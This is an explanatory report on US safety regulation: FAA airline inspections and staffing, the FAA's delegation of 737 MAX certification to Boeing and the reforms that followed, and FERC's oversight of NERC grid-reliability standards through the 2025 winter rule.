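The FAA's usual inspection was a spot check, in which an inspector might look over a parked aircraft, ride in a cockpit or watch a repair. The FAA carried out thousands of these, and according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999), inspectors reported no problems in 96% of them in fiscal years 1990 to 1996. Teams working from checklists found far more faults than individuals did, which suggests that the spot checks missed problems. In fiscal 1996, 70% of inspectors also left some of the violations they found out of the database. Some had settled them informally with the airline, and others wanted to avoid the paperwork.

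In October 1998 the FAA introduced the Air Transportation Oversight System for the ten largest passenger airlines, using ideas developed in the nuclear industry. A team first checks whether an airline has a sound system for controlling a given hazard, with written procedures and a person clearly in charge. It then checks whether employees follow that system day to day. With cargo like ValuJet's, a spot check might find one badly labeled box, while an inspector using the new method would ask who decides what may go in the hold, how contractors learn the rules and how the airline finds out when they break them.

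Checking an airline's management controls can catch faults before they show up on an aircraft. It also makes better use of a small staff, since an inspector could watch only a small fraction of the more than 16,000 scheduled flights that US airlines ran each day in the 1980s. But it is harder, because judging whether those controls work takes experience and knowledge of the company, while almost anyone with a checklist can spot a worn tire.

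The program suffered because the FAA allowed only seven months to turn the concept into a working system. One group of inspectors found that the new guidance did not cover 296 of about 2,300 regulatory requirements, including training in hazardous materials, which had been at issue in the ValuJet crash. Some inspectors had never worked with large aircraft. One team lost 11 of its 28 members to other FAA jobs. The FAA had planned to give each team an analyst to study the data, but spent the money on other priorities, including raises for air traffic controllers.

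The system also started with long-established carriers, although a young, fast-growing airline had prompted the reform. A separate program gave newly certified airlines closer attention for their first five years, but young airlines that were already flying got no extra oversight. GAO still judged the design a real improvement and advised the FAA to fix the system's problems before extending it.

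### Leniency in exchange for information

Inspectors learn about most mistakes only if somebody reports them, and people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. Starting in the 1970s, the FAA created programs that offer leniency in exchange for reports. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report unintentional errors to NASA, which removes their names, and a prompt report can spare a pilot a penalty. Under a program from the early 1990s, an airline gets a letter instead of a fine if it discloses its own violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it at once and fixes the cause. In another program, begun in 1997, a committee from the FAA, the airline and usually the union reviews employees' reports and agrees on a remedy. Airlines also share data from flight recorders, which the FAA generally agrees not to use for punishment. These protections don't cover crimes or deliberate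 violations.

The FAA pools much of this material with its own records to look for hazards that no single airline would notice, such as an airport approach where many crews come in too fast. In 2015 it extended the same approach to its enforcement generally, and its inspectors now try first to get a problem fixed and reserve strong penalties mainly for intentional or reckless violations.

The bargain works only if the airline stops the violation, so the FAA has to check that it does. In 2008 it emerged that the FAA had not done so at Southwest Airlines, which had flown 46 Boeing 737s on almost 60,000 flights without required inspections for fuselage cracks. Southwest disclosed the lapse to the FAA in March 2007 but kept the aircraft in service for about another week. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest knew and let it continue. Mechanics later found cracks in six of the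 aircraft.

Two other FAA inspectors, who had been raising concerns for some time, took the case to Congress. The FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million. It then checked whether other airlines were following similar orders, and American Airlines canceled more than 3,000 flights in April 2008 to reinspect wiring. From 2011 the FAA barred airlines from using its former inspectors as their representatives to the agency for two years after the inspectors left. The Southwest case involved the capture of one FAA office, and a larger staff would not have prevented it, because the FAA already had the information it needed.

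### The Colgan crash and the 2010 law

In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The captain pulled back on the controls when the aircraft warned of a stall, the opposite of the correct response. He had failed several flight tests, and Colgan did not know about all of them.

The Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010 required better sharing of pilots' records, new fatigue rules, and airline safety management systems, which are formal programs for finding and reducing hazards. The FAA made these systems compulsory in 2015. The act also raised the standard for co-pilots, who since 2013 have generally needed 1,500 hours of flying. Regional airlines dislike this rule because it shrinks the supply of pilots. Both pilots in the Colgan crash already had more than 1,500 hours. In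 an April 2026 letter, Senator Duckworth's office called the rule a key safety reform and criticized the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, who previously ran a regional airline, for his past efforts to undo it.

Congress also told the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) to find out whether the FAA was assigning inspectors sensibly. The resulting audit, *FAA Lacks a Reliable Model*, examined a staffing model that the FAA had introduced in October 2009. The FAA did not fully rely on the model's results, partly because the underlying data were incomplete, inaccurate and out of date. Regions continued to decide staffing in their own ways.

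### What the accident rate shows

From 1982 to 1998 US airlines had about 5 fatal accidents per 10 million flights, and GAO described the accident rate as roughly constant over two decades. From 2010 to 2019 they had six fatal accidents in more than 90 million flights, counting cargo carriers, or less than 0.7 per 10 million, a fall of more than 85%. After the 2009 Colgan Air crash, no US passenger airline had a mass-casualty crash until January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died.

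Oversight deserves some of the credit for the fall in the fatal accident rate, but nobody has shown how much. The number of inspectors more than doubled between 1983 and 1999 while the rate stayed flat, so adding inspectors had little visible effect on it by itself. The rate fell later, when the FAA was checking airlines' safety systems and collecting voluntary reports. Over the same years, warnings of terrain and other aircraft improved, engines became more reliable and simulators became more realistic. Fatal accidents also became rarer in Europe and Canada, which had different regulators but flew many of the same aircraft.

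Airlines adopted some of the technology because regulators required it. In 1998, for example, the FAA finally mandated fire protection in cargo holds like ValuJet's, and it later mandated terrain warning systems. The voluntary programs gave the FAA and airlines shared evidence about which hazards to address first. But the whole industry changed at about the same time, so researchers have no comparison group like the thrifts outside the Dallas district.

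Accidents are also too rare to show how well inspection is working in any given year. On behalf of GAO, McLure (1987) therefore proposed in *FAA Work Force Issues* that the FAA track how often and how seriously airlines broke safety rules. That requires inspectors to look for and record violations, which many were still not doing nine years later.

### The staffing record to 2026

The FAA's inspection force is much larger than it was in the 1980s, as the table shows. The figures up to 1987 are authorized positions, and the later ones are inspectors employed. All the figures include the many inspectors who oversee private flying and other work outside the airlines.

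| Fiscal year | Inspectors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1,580 | GAO |
| 1981 | 1,748 | GAO |
| 1983 | 1,494 | GAO |
| 1987 (planned) | 1,975 | GAO |
| 1999 | nearly 3,300 | GAO |
| Early 2010s | about 4,000 | DOT OIG |

The total has barely changed since. It was 4,086 in fiscal 2025, and the FAA wants to reach 4,888 by 2035, according to Ryan's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* (2026). The agency hired 338 inspectors in fiscal 2025 but lost 424, according to its *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* (2026). It plans to hire 351 in fiscal 2026 and expects to lose an average of 292 a year over the coming decade. If losses continued at the 2025 rate instead, hiring 351 a year would not prevent the force from shrinking further.

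Recruiting is slow because the FAA wants people with long experience in the industry, and airlines want them too. The average recruit to its aviation safety staff is 46 years old. For hard-to-fill posts, the FAA offers some inspectors $25,000 if they agree to stay for three years. At the end of fiscal 2025, it had only 980 non-supervisory inspectors assigned to overseeing air carriers.

The FAA still uses a model, now a more elaborate one, to estimate how many inspectors it needs. The model multiplies the average time inspectors have spent on each activity by the number of activities the FAA expects, and specialists then adjust the result. Past hours are a questionable baseline for an understaffed agency, since inspectors log no time on inspections they never do. The FAA says it tries to estimate how shortages change the work, but the forecast still starts from what its inspectors had time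 to do.

In March, the Department of Transportation's deputy inspector general told a House subcommittee that staffing shortages were making it hard for the FAA to complete all its required inspections (Behm, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, 2026). Behm reported that 33% of inspector positions were vacant at the office overseeing United Airlines. At the office for SkyWest, a regional carrier, turnover among managers had led the FAA to lose institutional knowledge and had delayed the correction of violations.

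Inspectors had also struggled to get records from airlines' safety management systems, although checking those systems is now central to their job. The FAA sometimes inspected remotely when conditions called for an on-site inspection. It uses inspection results in models that help decide where to inspect next, but the models don't account for the greater uncertainty of remote inspections. If an inspector misses a fault over a video link, the airline can therefore look safer than it is, and the next inspection may go elsewhere.

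## Aircraft certification: delegation to Boeing

The FAA also regulates the companies that build aircraft. Inspectors at an airline can find a worn part or a careless procedure, but they have to take the aircraft's design as given, so a mistake in approving a design affects every airline that buys the model.

An airliner needs three kinds of certificate before it can carry passengers. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the safety rules. A production certificate allows a factory to build copies of that design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

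### How the FAA approves a design

A manufacturer applies for a type certificate and agrees with the FAA on which rules will apply. The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which explain how it will show compliance with each rule by test, calculation or inspection. Company engineers produce the evidence, and someone acting for the government examines it and makes a formal finding of compliance.

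As part of this evidence, the company classifies each way a system could fail as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, based on its worst effect, and must show that more severe failures are less likely. A hazardous failure should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. The classification also affects how closely the FAA reviews a system.

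The FAA has never had enough engineers to make every certification finding itself. Federal law lets it delegate examination and testing to qualified private people, and for decades it appointed individual engineers at manufacturers as its designees. The manufacturers paid these engineers, but the FAA chose them and supervised their work on its behalf.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization program, which delegates to companies instead of individuals. The company sets up a unit and selects and manages its members, while the FAA approves the unit's manual and audits its work. Boeing's unit dates from 2009.

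The case for the change was that FAA engineers were scarce and spent much of their time on routine approvals. If companies handled those, the FAA could concentrate on new and risky features, and manufacturers would wait less. Company engineers also knew the technology. Regulators in most countries delegate some of this work for the same reasons. In October 2018, the month of the first 737 MAX crash, Congress went further and told the FAA to delegate fully the functions listed in a company's approved manual, unless safety or the public interest required otherwise.

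### The MAX's flight-control software

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing developed it to compete with Airbus's A320neo and gave it larger, more efficient engines, which sat farther forward and tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

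MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty vane could set it off.

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers of the MAX program approved a stronger version that worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS could activate again.

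Two investigations reconstructed how this system was approved. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, led by a former head of the NTSB, wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called that report "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The House report is harsher on both Boeing and the FAA than the technical review, but the two agree on most of the facts.

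### How Boeing assessed the risk

Boeing's safety assessment classed one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, so its probability had to be 1 in 10 million or less. Boeing argued that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range only 1 time in 1,000, so a system failure probability of 1 in 10,000 was enough (1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000). The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a misuse of the 1-in-1,000 figure, which FAA guidance provides for choosing test flights. Both crashes began in ordinary flight soon after takeoff, not in the rare conditions Boeing's calculation assumed.

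The assessment also depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance for test flights assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. A full 2.5-degree movement took about nine seconds.

The review team found no studies supporting the four-second assumption, part of which went back to the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot needed more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic." Four members of Boeing's approval unit knew of this, and the House committee found no sign that any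 of them had told the FAA, although the rules did not require them to.

### How the changes escaped review

Boeing certified the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft. Under the FAA's changed-product rule, a manufacturer must reassess the parts it changes and any parts those changes affect. The MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensors as the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so nobody had to reassess them. The sensors did affect MCAS, but the rule did not cover unchanged parts that affect changed ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, so it wanted the rule itself rewritten.

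Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look minor. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that pilots of older 737s could fly without new simulator training. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact." A member of the approval unit agreed.

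The FAA first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's unit and later delegated more, including the MCAS safety documents it had initially kept. Boeing did not update some of the plans and safety assessments when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the analysis remained in Boeing's internal papers. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the details were spread across several documents sent to different groups.

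Hours after the two managers approved the stronger MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA group that set pilot training agreed. It did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash, and most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the approval.

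The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's unit also had only 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while the unit had about 1,500. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program, and some of them were new to the work. The same engineers had to audit the unit and make the findings that the FAA had not delegated.

Members of the unit were under pressure from the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure," and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A member with a concern had to try to resolve it within the unit before going to FAA engineers. In 2015 and 2016, unit members asked whether one bad sensor could trigger MCAS and whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. Boeing did not resolve these concerns, and the House committee found that a member who had raised them did not pass them on to the FAA.

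### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, MCAS activated on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia because a newly installed, refurbished sensor was giving false readings. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew cut electrical power to the stabilizer. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but left out the stabilizer problem. The next day, on Lion Air flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

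In November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with an uncontrolled stabilizer, but the order did not mention MCAS. An FAA analysis in December estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

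China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13. The grounding lasted until November 2020. The FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and activate only once per event, and required pilots to train in a simulator.

### What Congress changed in December 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act kept company approval units but gave the FAA more control over them. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new unit member at the large manufacturers. Previously the company chose them. A supervisor who interferes with a member's work can face a civil penalty, and the company may not stop members from talking directly to the FAA.

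The law also addressed how MCAS had escaped close review. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the aircraft's control surfaces without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress authorized money to hire specialists and ordered an expert panel to examine the approval units and safety culture of large manufacturers.

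The FAA has carried out much of this, though slowly. It named the panel's members only in January 2023. The panel's February 2024 report found that Boeing had reorganized its unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish the unit's members through their pay and furlough ranking. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety. In 2024 the FAA extended its requirement for safety management systems to manufacturers and finished an update to its rule on system safety assessments that an advisory group had recommended in 2001. It had not finished revising the changed-product rule by then, and that work requires agreement with foreign regulators.

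The FAA used its new authority in certifying the smaller MAX 7, which it approved in August 2026. The FAA (2026) reported that its own staff had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' responses. It also required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system. Approval took almost a decade, partly because of the anti-ice redesign, so the extra scrutiny does not account for all of the delay.

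Congress set a deadline of December 2022 for certifying aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system, then exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In return, airlines must eventually add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings to every MAX. The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, which triggered the requirements for the whole fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

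### The door plug and the production cap

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. All 177 people on board survived. Boeing workers had removed the plug at the factory so that others could repair rivets, then put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the reinstallation.

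The FAA grounded similar aircraft and audited Boeing's factory for six weeks. According to an internal FAA presentation, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks on its production process. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that June that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too heavily on checking paperwork. The FAA moved more inspectors onto the factory floor. The NTSB later blamed the accident mainly on Boeing but also criticized the FAA for failing to correct Boeing's repeated lapses in recording such work.

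The FAA also limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, a cap that Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025) described as unprecedented. A cap can be a much stronger penalty than a fine, because a manufacturer earns most of its money when it delivers aircraft. The $3.1 million that the FAA sought from Boeing in September 2025 for hundreds of alleged violations was a small fraction of the price of one MAX. The FAA alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the approval unit to sign off on an aircraft the member considered noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Congress had outlawed that kind of pressure less than three years before the alleged violations began.

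The cap had little immediate effect on output, because quality problems and a strike kept production below 38 a month until the second quarter of 2025. After that, it gave the FAA leverage, since Boeing could not speed up without passing a review. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspectors examined the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). By the summer of 2026 the limit was 47, and Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* found that Boeing was struggling to reach that rate because wing production was lagging.

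### Returning approvals to Boeing

The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In May 2025 it renewed the authority of Boeing's approval unit for three years. In September 2025 it began returning the certificate work to Boeing, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

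Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates on July 20, 2026, after FAA and Boeing inspections had produced comparable findings for eight months. The FAA (2026) said it would continue to inspect and audit the factories. Boeing has since started a new MAX assembly line in Everett, Washington. In November, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that the FAA had added the line to Boeing's production certificate but still had to finish an audit before deliveries could begin.

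The FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks, which gave the FAA a direct comparison of a kind regulators rarely have. But the comparison covered only the final inspection, and Boeing knew that the FAA was watching. Matching results show that Boeing's staff were about as good at this check as the FAA's, but not that either group would find a fault hidden behind a cabin wall. The FAA was issuing MAX certificates when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines jet in 2023, and it did not catch the missing bolts. This supports the FAA's decision to move its inspectors to earlier stages of production.

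### Did delegation fail, or did the FAA keep too little skill?

Boeing's unit failed to do its job on the MAX. Its members worked for a company with a schedule to meet, and several knew things about MCAS that the FAA needed to know. The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The expert panel's findings on pay, and the later allegation of pressure over a delivery, suggest that the conflict of interest outlasted the 2020 reforms.

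US airlines nevertheless had a very good safety record under delegation. The review team's chair said that only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. But most of the aircraft flying in that decade dated from before 2009, when individual designees still answered to the FAA, so the record is stronger evidence for the old arrangement than for company units.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA oversees it adequately. It thought that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. If FAA engineers had understood the system, they would likely have demanded a separate analysis of the new way it used the stabilizer. This is good evidence that the FAA lacked crucial knowledge during certification. Extra engineers would not have been enough if Boeing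 had still not shared the crucial facts. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

In some cases the FAA had the expertise but did not use it, a problem that more engineers would not solve. FAA specialists objected to a lightning-protection feature on the 787, but the agency's managers overruled them and sided with Boeing. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents doubted that the agency would address safety concerns.

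The two explanations are hard to separate because delegation can itself weaken the agency's skills. The review team suspected that some FAA engineers had taken so little part in the work that they lacked the technical insight to judge Boeing's compliance. The evidence therefore favors keeping some difficult design work inside the agency, even when a company could do it faster, and the 2020 law and the MAX 7 review both moved in that direction. The certificates Boeing regained in 2026 cover the final check of finished aircraft, which is much easier than judging new flight-control software.

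## Electricity: a private standards body under a federal regulator

The FAA writes the safety rules for aircraft and lets Boeing carry out many of the checks. In 2005, Congress let a private organization also write the rules for the US power grid, as long as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved them. FERC regulates wholesale electricity, the power one company sells to another, and the high-voltage lines that carry it.

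### Competitors on a shared grid

Until the 1990s, most US utilities owned the power plants and lines in their territory and had no competitors. In 1992, Congress made it easier for independent companies to build plants and sell the output to utilities. In 1996, FERC ordered utilities that owned transmission lines to carry other sellers' power on the same terms as their own. In several regions, plant owners began selling through daily auctions.

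These companies still depended on one another. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and when a line fails, its power shifts to other lines and can overload them. One company's mistake can black out its neighbors. After a large blackout in the Northeast in 1965, utilities formed a council to write reliability standards for the whole industry. Compliance was voluntary and relied on peer pressure, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), a history by two FERC lawyers.

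Competition weakened that pressure, because a company that skimped on maintenance could now undercut its neighbors. In 1997 a panel appointed by the council recommended that the council seek legal power to enforce its standards, and a government task force agreed. The council's board approved a draft law in February 1999 with broad industry support. Several bills in Congress included it, but none passed.

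### California and the 2003 blackout

California opened its wholesale market in 1998. Its utilities had to buy power in daily auctions, while the state froze the rates they could charge most customers. Wholesale prices rose several-fold from the summer of 2000, when demand was high and dry weather had cut hydroelectric output. Energy traders such as Enron made matters worse. Enron scheduled power flows that appeared to overload certain lines, then collected payments for relieving the congestion. It also moved power out of the state and back in to avoid California's price cap. The grid operator ordered rolling blackouts, and the state's largest utility filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

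FERC's staff concluded in 2003 that short supply and a badly designed market were the root causes of California's 2000–01 electricity crisis, and that manipulation had made it worse. But FERC had no general ban on manipulation to enforce. It could fine companies at most $10,000 a day, and only for a few kinds of violation.

The second failure began in Ohio on August 14, 2003. Power lines sagged into trees that a utility had not trimmed, and its operators did not notice because their alarm software had failed. The outages spread across eight states and part of Canada, cut power to about 50 million people and cost roughly $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had violated the council's standards and that these violations contributed directly to the blackout, but the council had no power to fine them.

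### What Congress set up in 2005

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 responded to the two failures in different ways. It banned manipulation of wholesale power markets, had FERC enforce the ban directly, and raised the maximum fine to $1 million a day for each violation. For reliability, Congress adopted the council's draft law almost word for word.

Congress had considered having FERC set reliability standards. Moot (2010) recounts in *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?* that Senator Tom Daschle proposed this, while Senator Craig Thomas argued for self-regulation. Thomas pointed out that the work was highly technical and would require a large staff. The grid also extends into Canada and Mexico, where a US agency cannot set the rules.

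Under the law, now in the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* section, FERC certifies a single organization to write and enforce the standards. The organization must be independent of the companies it regulates but give them a fair part in its decisions. Charges on electricity users fund its work.

The organization submits each proposed standard to FERC, which approves it or sends it back. FERC must give "due weight" to the organization's technical expertise. It can also order the organization to submit a standard on a particular problem. The organization can fine companies, subject to FERC's review, and FERC can impose fines on its own. FERC applied the $1 million-a-day limit to these penalties as well.

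In 2006 FERC certified the industry's council, by then called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In March 2007 it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC proposed and asked for more information on the rest. FERC had mainly regulated markets until then, but it had a working reliability program in about a year and a half because it could start from standards the industry already knew.

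### Who decides what a standard says

FERC thought many of the 83 standards were weak, but it approved them so that they could take effect, and ordered NERC to revise 56 of them. That order contained more than 330 instructions, and by March 2016 FERC had issued 819 in total. FERC has sent back only three proposed standards outright.

Teams of industry volunteers draft NERC's standards, which normally need a two-thirds vote of a body of companies and other interested parties. NERC had expected to complete most standards within 12 months, but they took an average of nearly 22. After three years, it had answered only about 15% of the instructions FERC gave it in 2007. Companies complained that the revisions took engineers away from their jobs and that FERC's instructions were too detailed.

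In one case, voters on NERC's standards had indefinitely delayed a change that FERC had ordered. FERC's *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* (2010) therefore required NERC to change its procedures so that a vote could no longer block compliance. NERC and the industry objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC replied that September that NERC had to carry out FERC's instructions but could choose how.

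Moot, a former FERC general counsel who later represented utilities, thought FERC was undermining self-regulation. He wanted it to set broad goals and accept any standard that NERC could rationally justify, even if FERC preferred a different one.

In 2011 NERC adopted a rule, Section 321, for cases in which the normal process fails to carry out a FERC order. NERC's board can hold a conference and then a vote that needs only 60% approval, or it can have NERC's staff prepare the standard. The board first used this power in 2024.

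### Protecting power plants from winter

In February 2011 a cold front shut down power plants in Texas and the Southwest, and grid operators had to cut off customers. That August, investigators from FERC and NERC recommended that plant owners maintain insulation and heating on exposed equipment, put up wind breaks and train their staff every year.

In September 2012 a NERC committee accepted a request for a mandatory winter standard and set up a drafting team of five people, all of whom worked for power companies. The team was about to publish a revised proposal when, on April 2, 2013, NERC's staff told it that two other committees wanted the project stopped. Those committees blamed the 2011 outages on a failure to share knowledge, and preferred a voluntary guideline that one of them had approved a month earlier. NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons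 Learned* (2013) recommended dropping the standard, and noted that the "prevailing opinion of the industry" was against it.

First and Faugust call this perhaps "one of the most regrettable missteps" in NERC's history. FERC shares the responsibility because it had the power to order a winter standard. In 2013 and 2014 it ordered standards on solar storms and physical attacks on the grid, but it left winter protection to the guideline.

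Cold weather shut down many plants again in 2014 and 2018. In July 2019 another joint report recommended a mandatory standard. Around that time, a third of the plant owners and operators surveyed still had no winter provisions. NERC resumed work on a standard but was still drafting it when a much worse storm hit Texas in February 2021 (S&P Global, 2021).

For more than two days in February 2021, Texas was missing generating capacity equal to nearly half its record winter demand. Early on February 15, the state's grid operator had nine minutes to prevent a further wave of automatic plant shutdowns that could have blacked out its entire system. It cut off customers in time, but some went without power for up to four days. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, many of hypothermia or carbon monoxide poisoning, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather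 Outages in Texas* (2021).

A mandatory standard would probably have helped a great deal. Freezing equipment caused 44% of the plant failures in Texas and neighboring states, and 81% of those happened at temperatures the plants were supposedly designed to withstand. Seventy-eight generating units had no winter plan. But natural gas supply problems caused a further 27% of the failures, largely because wells and processing plants had frozen or lost power. NERC's standards cover the grid and its power plants, including those in Texas, but not gas wells.

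After the storm, NERC and FERC went through four versions of the winter rules:

| Standard | NERC submitted it | FERC approved it | In force | What FERC still wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-2: winter plans for each plant | June 2021 | August 2021 | April 2023 | Nothing |
| EOP-012-1: freeze protection | October 2022 | February 2023 | Replaced before it took effect | Clear limits on exemptions; deadlines for repairs |
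| EOP-012-2 | February 2024 | June 2024 | October 2024 | Tighter exemptions, checked by NERC; shorter deadlines |
| EOP-012-3 | April 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 | Reports every two years until 2034 |

Exemptions caused most of the trouble. The first freeze-protection standard let an owner avoid the work by declaring a technical, commercial or operational obstacle, and nobody had to check the claim. FERC approved the standard but ordered NERC to close the loophole. FERC was not satisfied with the second version either, and gave NERC nine months to write a third.

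Companies and other voters then rejected two drafts in late 2024. In January 2025 NERC's board used its Section 321 power for the second time, and a smaller group prepared the final text, according to T&D World's *NERC Files Proposed Reliability Standard EOP-012-3* (2025). FERC approved it on September 18 and made it effective on October 1, earlier than NERC had proposed, so that it would apply that winter. The standard took effect 14 years after the first recommendations and more than four and a half years after the Texas storm.

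The standard requires plants to be able to run at an extreme cold temperature calculated from local weather records. If a plant fails in the cold, its owner must generally fix the cause before the following December. Owners of existing plants that need new equipment have up to four years to install it. They can still claim an exemption, for example if the cost would force a plant to close early, but a regional body that enforces NERC's standards must approve the claim. Owners must review their exemptions at least every three years.

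A council of grid operators and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told FERC that parts of this test were too subjective. The Union also warned that a plant owner might get support for its claim from an affiliated company. FERC declined to change the text in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025), because companies had faced shifting drafts since 2021 and needed to start complying. Instead, it told NERC to report, starting by October 2026, how many exemptions the regional bodies approve and how much generating capacity those exemptions cover.

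### Standards, fines and outages

By the mid-2010s NERC had about 100 standards. FERC has since let it drop more than 100 individual requirements, most of them redundant or of little use. Enforcement was also too rigid at first, with NERC and its regional bodies documenting minor violations as thoroughly as serious ones. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and the backlog grew so large that in October 2009 NERC asked FERC to approve 564 penalties in a single filing. NERC then began to focus on the violations that posed the greatest risk.

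Companies settle nearly all their cases. FERC has fully re-examined the facts behind only one of NERC's penalties, a fine of $52,000. Some fines are much larger, such as the $25 million that Florida Power & Light agreed to pay over a 2008 blackout. The high settlement rate could mean that the penalties are well founded or that most are too small to be worth contesting.

The best evidence that the standards work is the record on trees, which contributed to several major blackouts before 2003. Companies must now control the vegetation around major transmission lines, and no tree-related failure has set off a cascade since. The worst such failure in that time, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers. First and Faugust acknowledge that luck may have played a part. But operators' poor awareness of grid conditions, another cause of the 2003 blackout, contributed to large blackouts in 2008 and 2011.

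NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) found that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe. NERC is judging its own work, but it also publishes unfavorable figures. Utility Dive reported that unplanned outages took 9.2% of conventional generating capacity out of service in 2025, compared with a historical rate that rarely exceeded 8%. Aging coal plants were a large part of the problem, and the winter standard is too new to have had much effect on these figures.

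### When NERC is slow

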